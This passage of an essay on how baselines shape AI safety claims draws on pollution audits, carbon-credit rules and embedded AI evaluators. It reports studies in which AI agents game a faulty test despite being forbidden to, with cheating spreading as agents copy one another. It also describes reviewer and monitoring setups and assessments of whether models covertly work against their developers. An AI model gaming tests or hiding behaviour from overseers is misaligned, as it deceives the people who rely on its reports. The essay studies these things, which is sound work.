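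*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) randomises reviews within a single run. Whenever a customer-service agent proposes an action, such as cancelling an order, the experiment randomly determines whether a reviewer checks it first. Each run therefore yields several comparisons. The value of a review varied a lot with the type of action and the state of the task, so a company could use this design to decide when to review if reviewing time is limited. The design assumes that one run doesn't affect another, which is false once agents can read each other's work.

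Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens then, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to report a problem they couldn't solve. Vaid varied what they could see of their teammates' work:

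| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |

Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat offers little protection. In experiments with automatic labels, most agents copied even a rejected cheat. How well the AI reviewer did depends on the baseline. Rejection cut copying by almost two-thirds compared with acceptance, but cheating was still about five times as common as among agents who never saw the cheat. These ratios are rough because the figures come from three experiments. A rejected cheat no longer has the team's approval, but it still shows other agents how to pass the faulty test. Vaid suggests testing whether it helps to remove rejected work from the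 shared record.

Warnings worked better if they came early. When the cheat had no label, a chat message from an honest agent cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated despite a warning. The results also depend on the model. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times when Vaid showed it an accepted cheat.

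*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of organising agents. A project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers set a safety goal and a cost goal that no program could meet together. They scored safety by the share of sepsis cases the program caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams scored 59 points lower on safety than a single agent doing the whole job. With the older Opus 4.1, the gap was about 5 points.

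These are the average gains over an ordinary team, across five models:

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 |

Naming a safety lead brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on average, though its effect was uneven on two of the models. Group chat and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. But with about 30 runs per arrangement on each model, this result is only weak evidence that group chat does nothing, and the estimated gain from group chat was almost half that from a safety lead. The researchers also ran a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety, to check whether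 an arrangement helped only because it mentioned safety. Comparing the arrangement with ordinary teams couldn't rule that out.

### What more runs cannot settle

Repetition reduces random error, but it doesn't make a simulation more realistic. With 84 runs on each side and results near 50%, the standard error of a difference is about 7.7 percentage points, and 8,400 runs on each side would cut it to 0.8. If the same safety measure works 10 points worse in a real company, extra runs of the simulation won't reveal it.

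An experiment can also have many agents but test only a few situations. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater. On one programming problem, cheating spread to 30% of the agents within a few rounds. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings held cheating on the first problem to 12%, but that comparison has 764 agents on each side, or only four networks. Because agents in a network copy each other, the true sample size is closer to four than to 764.

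Agent experiments are most convincing when the claim is about agents. A company that wants to know whether its coding agents need a safety lead can test the same models it will use, on tasks taken from its own work. Simulated users are weaker evidence for claims about people, because a simulated scammer doesn't lose money when a scam fails or spend a month looking for a way round the filter. Agents may also recognise that they are being tested, and a comparison between arrangements will be misleading if one arrangement makes the test more obvious than another.

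### Harms too rare to count

No study design can compare the number of pandemics with and without a filter when none have occurred. Three years without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an underlying rate as high as one a year. Any precise figure a developer gave would therefore be mostly guesswork, but waiting for a well-founded one would mean never reporting anything.

Researchers can report bounds, a range that must contain the effect if stated assumptions hold. IZA World of Labor's *Randomized control trials in an imperfect world* recommends them for trials in which some people don't take the treatment they were assigned. Bounds also work when outcomes are missing. Suppose a developer's filter blocks 100 attempted attacks, all of which would have succeeded without it. The developer later learns that 30 of the attackers succeeded with another tool and 50 gave up, but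 can't trace the other 20. The filter prevented 50 attacks if all 20 succeeded elsewhere and 70 if none did, so the true number is between 50 and 70.

For a catastrophe, the bounds are much wider. If experts put the yearly risk without a safeguard between 0.1% and 2%, and tests suggest that the safeguard stops 40% to 90% of attempts, then it lowers the yearly risk by 0.04 to 1.8 percentage points. Most of this 45-fold range comes from the baseline, which varies 20-fold, while the safeguard's performance varies only about twofold. Better evidence about how many people would attempt an attack, and how many would succeed, could therefore narrow the range a lot, whereas more red-teaming would barely narrow it.

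The usual alternative is to measure an intermediate outcome, one that is more common than the harm and lies on the causal path to it. For example, *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested pop-up warnings with 45 chatbot users and measured their awareness of the risks and whether they used chatbots differently. Such outcomes make a small study possible, but a safeguard can improve them without reducing the harm.

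Here is how that could happen with a filter against weapons instructions:

| | People seeking instructions | Chance that each succeeds once they have them | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 90 | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| Experts | 10 | 10% | 1.00 |

If the filter stops every novice and no expert, the number of people who get instructions falls by 90%. The developer's measurement would be accurate, but expected attacks would fall by only about 8%, from 1.09 to 1.00, because the people the filter stopped were unlikely to succeed anyway.

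Vaid's AI reviewer is a real case of the same problem. It approved only one of 172 cheats, a nearly perfect catch rate, but a third of the agents that saw the cheats then cheated too.

An intermediate outcome can also miss a real benefit. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether each team tested the whole program, whether it noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases, and whether it tried to fix the problem. These steps accounted for 76% of the gain from naming a safety lead but only 6% of the gain from a written specification, which seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them test more. Someone who measured only testing would have judged the specification useless. The researchers didn't randomly assign teams to test or not, so the percentages may partly reflect other differences between runs.

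An intermediate outcome, such as a model's refusal rate, deserves more trust if trials have shown that safeguards that improve it also reduce harm. Developers could test this with scams, which victims report often enough to count. If filters that refuse more scam requests don't reduce the number of victims, a high refusal rate for weapons requests shouldn't reassure anyone. Even if the filters do reduce it, using refusals to measure protection against weapons assumes that people who want to build weapons respond to a refusal much as scammers do.

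## Who sets, checks and publishes the baseline

Suppose a developer runs a scam-filter trial properly, and counts 300 scam accounts per 100,000 without the filter and 210 with it. It announces a 30% fall, without mentioning that its older filter would have held the number at 240. Compared with the older filter, which the developer would otherwise have used, the new one cut scam accounts by 12.5%. An auditor who checked the trial's two counts would find them correct, and one who hoped for another contract would have little reason to ask about the older filter. If the trial had gone badly, the developer could have chosen not to publish it.

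The design was sound, so better statistics would not help here. The remaining safeguards concern who chooses the comparison, who pays the person checking it, and who decides what outsiders can read. Economists have run a large experiment on who pays the checker.

### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

Factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses its own auditor and pays the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, those plants had auditors on different terms:

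1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from an independent agency returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeats.

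Toward the end of the second year, the same engineers took readings at some of the plants that had kept the old system. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. The false readings were often just below the limit, where they attract less attention than a violation or a suspiciously clean result. The new terms cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution at the treated plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

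Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new terms applied. Gujarat's written rules were already sensible. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit a plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants typically paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

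The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The repeat visits also look powerful. If each false reading has an independent 20% chance of a second visit, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one checked.

Duflo and colleagues list carbon offsets among the markets where the audited firm picks and pays its auditor. But their remedy would only partly work for offsets, because nobody can go back and measure the trees that loggers would have cut without a project, the way engineers can remeasure a chimney's emissions. Independent, well-paid auditors would make the measured forest loss more accurate, but the baseline would improve only if someone other than the developer chose the forecast.

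### Giving every forest a share of one forecast

Verra did this in November 2023 with a new rulebook called VM0048. Under the older rules, developers chose a reference region and a forecasting method, which is how many forest projects came to claim several times the deforestation they prevented. Under VM0048, Verra obtains data on past deforestation for a whole jurisdiction, such as a country or a state, and allocates the expected loss to individual forests using a map of where clearing is most likely. If F is the jurisdiction's forecast loss and rᵢ is the risk the map gives to forest i, the forest's baseline is

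B̂ᵢ = F × rᵢ / (sum of the risks of all forests)

Suppose the jurisdiction has been losing 20,000 hectares a year and one project's forest carries 2% of the total risk. That project's baseline is 400 hectares a year. The baselines of all the forests in the jurisdiction add up to 20,000, so the developers can't collectively claim to have saved more forest than was forecast to be lost. Under the older rules they could, because each developer made a separate forecast.

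But F is still a forecast. If a new national policy halves deforestation everywhere, the project in the example can do nothing and still claim 200 hectares a year. Selective enrolment also remains a problem, because owners whose forests the map rates as riskier than they are have the most to gain by joining.

Verra also shortened the life of a baseline from ten years to six, but this can leave most of the error in place. Suppose loss at a site had been steady at 400 hectares a year and then begins to fall by 5% a year for reasons unrelated to the project. A baseline fixed at 400 for ten years is too high by about 950 hectares in total. If the developer replaces it after six years with the average of the previous ten, the total error is still about 800 hectares, because the new average includes years before the decline. Averaging over fewer years would track the trend more closely but would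 also make the baseline more sensitive to one bad fire season.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on this reform only indirectly, because the large evaluations by Tang and colleagues and by Swinfield and colleagues covered projects under the older rules. Swinfield and colleagues traced much of the excess to reference regions and forecasting models, and VM0048 targets both problems by taking those choices away from developers. Its risk maps may still predict clearing poorly, as developers' own forecasting models did when researchers checked them against past deforestation.

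When Verra chooses the baseline, it also has some interest in a high one, because it charges a fee for each credit it issues and a higher baseline produces more credits. But it gains less from any one project than the developer does, and it has a great deal to lose from another scandal.

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an independent body set up to define a good credit, checks the certifiers. Its Core Carbon Principles require that reductions would not have occurred without the income from credits. In August 2024 the Council refused its label to eight renewable energy rulebooks because their additionality tests were too weak. Those rulebooks covered about 236 million unsold or unused credits. The Council approved VM0048 that November.

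Calel and colleagues found that more than half of India's credited wind farms would have gone ahead anyway, which supports the refusal. But because a blanket refusal judges rulebooks instead of projects, it also excludes any of the others that really needed the money. Approving a rulebook has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't establish that each developer has applied the rules honestly. The Chinese pig farms that Badgley and Chay examined faced a reasonable test, and some seem to have passed it only by leaving out their energy savings.

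### Discounts, and the projects they drive out

A certifier could discount a whole class of credits instead of accepting or refusing it. If it thinks that 40% of the tonnes claimed by a type of project are real, it issues 0.4 credits per tonne claimed. On average, each credit would then represent one real tonne.

One objection to a discount is that it changes who takes part. In a simple example, 100 projects each claim one tonne, and buyers pay $10 a credit. Forty of the projects are real, with costs spread evenly from $0 to $10 a tonne. The other 60 do nothing and cost nothing.

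| Credits issued per tonne claimed | Real projects that stay | Worthless projects that stay | Real tonnes per credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 40 | 60 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 16 | 60 | 0.53 |
| 0.21 | 8 | 60 | 0.56 |

With the first discount, a real project earns only $4 per tonne, so the 24 real projects with higher costs drop out. The certifier sees that only 16 of the remaining 76 projects are real and cuts the rate to 0.21, which causes half of those 16 to drop out. Each credit improves a little, but real climate protection falls by four-fifths.

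This assumes the price stays at $10. If buyers believed that each discounted credit stood for a whole tonne and paid $25 for it, a real project would earn 0.4 × $25, or $10, and all 40 would stay. A real tonne also cost buyers $25 before the discount, when $1,000 bought 100 credits but only 40 real tonnes. So the discount works if buyers care about real tonnes, but backfires if they mostly want the cheapest credit that counts. Buyers have had little reason to complain about bad credits, so I expect the discount to backfire more often than not, unless a regulator limits which credits companies may use.

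Discounts do much less damage when the certifier can tell projects apart. A flare at an abandoned coal mine might have its credits cut by 5%, and a profitable wind farm by 90%. Similarly, an AI regulator that halved every company's claimed filter effect would penalise the developer that tested against adaptive attackers along with the one that tested against last year's prompts, and would give neither a reason to test better.

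### Evaluators inside the companies

AI developers have mostly chosen their own baselines and reported their own results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it had the final say over what went into its system cards, even when outsiders had tested its models.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish its own risk assessments. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

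A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Beyond that, the terms vary:

| Assessor | Access | Scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Assessments of the company's risks | Redaction of sensitive information, no veto |
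| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Redaction, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's general terms |
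| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected internal tests | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Redaction; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study models' internal activity | Monitoring and debugging of training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce is unusually candid about the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out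 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September.

These arrangements include parts of the Gujarat reform. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took none from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. But each developer still picks its assessor, and no second team returns unannounced to repeat a fifth of the work. An unpaid evaluator can also depend on a company for access. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

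The second point is hard to dispute. On the first, METR's record so far doesn't look like that of Gujarat's auditors. In May, METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic had relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, because its models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

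### What readers get after the redactions

In its November work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

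That right is valuable because readers at least learn how much of the argument is missing, but it doesn't let outsiders repeat the analysis. Redaction to slow down competitors may be good for safety, but the same power could be used to hide an embarrassing baseline. Only the evaluators can tell which has happened, so the public has to trust them.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what a private version can add. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up in research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR could also read, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

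Anthropic's public sentence, unlike a Gujarat auditor's invented reading, accurately summarized the company's best guess, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But a reader who saw only "not yet" would have thought the company was further below the threshold than it believed it was.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing companies' claims about risk is premature, because companies seldom make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to confirm or refute them. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI tries this with four claims, one of which is that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not get the model to subvert its developers. Someone must decide what counts as "strong"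 before that claim can be tested, and if OpenAI decides, it is again setting the baseline.

The first assessments at OpenAI also focus on models during training and internal use. They do not cover many of the claims the public hears most often, such as the share of attacks a filter stops or how much a chatbot helps a novice.

### Reporting who was in the control group

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, *STREAM* (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, 2025), after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It comes with a three-page template.

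Under STREAM, a developer that compares a model with people should report who those people were, how many took part, how it recruited them and how they scored. It should also describe the time, tools and incentives they had. A developer with no human comparison should explain why and give readers another way to interpret the model's score. In either case, the developer should state which results would have changed its conclusion and how long its staff had to consider the evidence before release.

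These details would have helped with several trials. For example, outside reviewers of Anthropic's RNA design task had to estimate the human participants' resources from costs. A developer that has to write down which result would change its conclusion is also more likely to notice a threshold that can't be reached, like the one in the Claude Opus 4 planning trial.

The first version of STREAM focuses on benchmark tests of what a model can do, so it suits a set of human scores better than an eight-week trial. It doesn't cover claims that a safeguard works. STREAM also sets standards only for reporting, so a company could comply despite a badly chosen control group as long as it described the group in full, though readers would then be able to see the problem.

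### Legal duties in California and Europe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models need more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it applies mitigations, checks before deployment whether they are adequate, and uses third parties to assess their effectiveness. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

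The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That should deter invented results. It is less clear whether the ban applies to a true figure measured against a flattering baseline, such as the 30% in the scam-filter example. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

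The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers the evidence in more detail. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories must use mitigations that hold up under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and retraining, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. In the report, they must describe the mitigations and their limitations, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and state the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

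The last requirement is close to an expiry date for a safety claim. The Code also calls for independent external evaluation, unless a company can't find qualified evaluators or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The second exception again depends on the choice of reference point, since the company has to argue that the older model is a fair comparison.

Californians therefore get published documents with fairly little detail, while the AI Office gets a detailed report that the public may see only in summary. Neither text specifies which baseline to use when claiming that a mitigation works. That is defensible while the methods are changing so quickly, but it lets the company making the claim choose the baseline, which is the most influential choice.

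### Five things to disclose

A developer could make that choice visible on a single page. Here is an invented entry for a company that says its filter "cuts successful requests for malicious software by 90%":

| Disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| The baseline and who chose it | The same model with the filter off; the company's safeguards team chose it on 1 March, before testing |
| Alternatives it rejected | The older filter that this one replaces; attackers' access to the best open-weight model |
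| The result under each | 90% fewer successes than with no filter; 50% fewer than with the older filter; 36% fewer if 60% of blocked attempts succeed elsewhere |
| The date it expires | 1 September, or the release of the next model if that comes first |
| What would count as failure | More than 20% of attempts succeed when an outside team retests with new attacks |

All three results can be correct. A customer choosing between this filter and none would want the 90%, the company's engineers would want the 50%, and a government interested in the total number of attacks would want the 36%. The 36% will go out of date soonest, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months.

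Developers and evaluators already publish some of this. OpenAI gave three different reductions for one GPT-5 update. METR's November assessment is a better example, because it reports how its main estimate changes under other analysis choices. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would be a baseline error, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

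A company could game the list by rejecting two absurd alternatives and leaving out the awkward one, or by setting a failure condition that no test would ever meet. Leaving out an alternative would be much riskier if an outside evaluator added one baseline of their own. The date in the first row matters because a company that has already seen the results can pick its baseline to suit them. The researchers who ran the Active Site laboratory trial dealt with this by publicly registering their main outcome before they started, and a developer could similarly file the first, second and fifth rows with an evaluator.

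Some details, particularly the prompts that got through, would help attackers. The company can share those with the evaluator alone, since readers need to know what it compared and what it found, but seldom need the prompts. The evaluator could then repeat a random fifth of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, without telling the company which ones.
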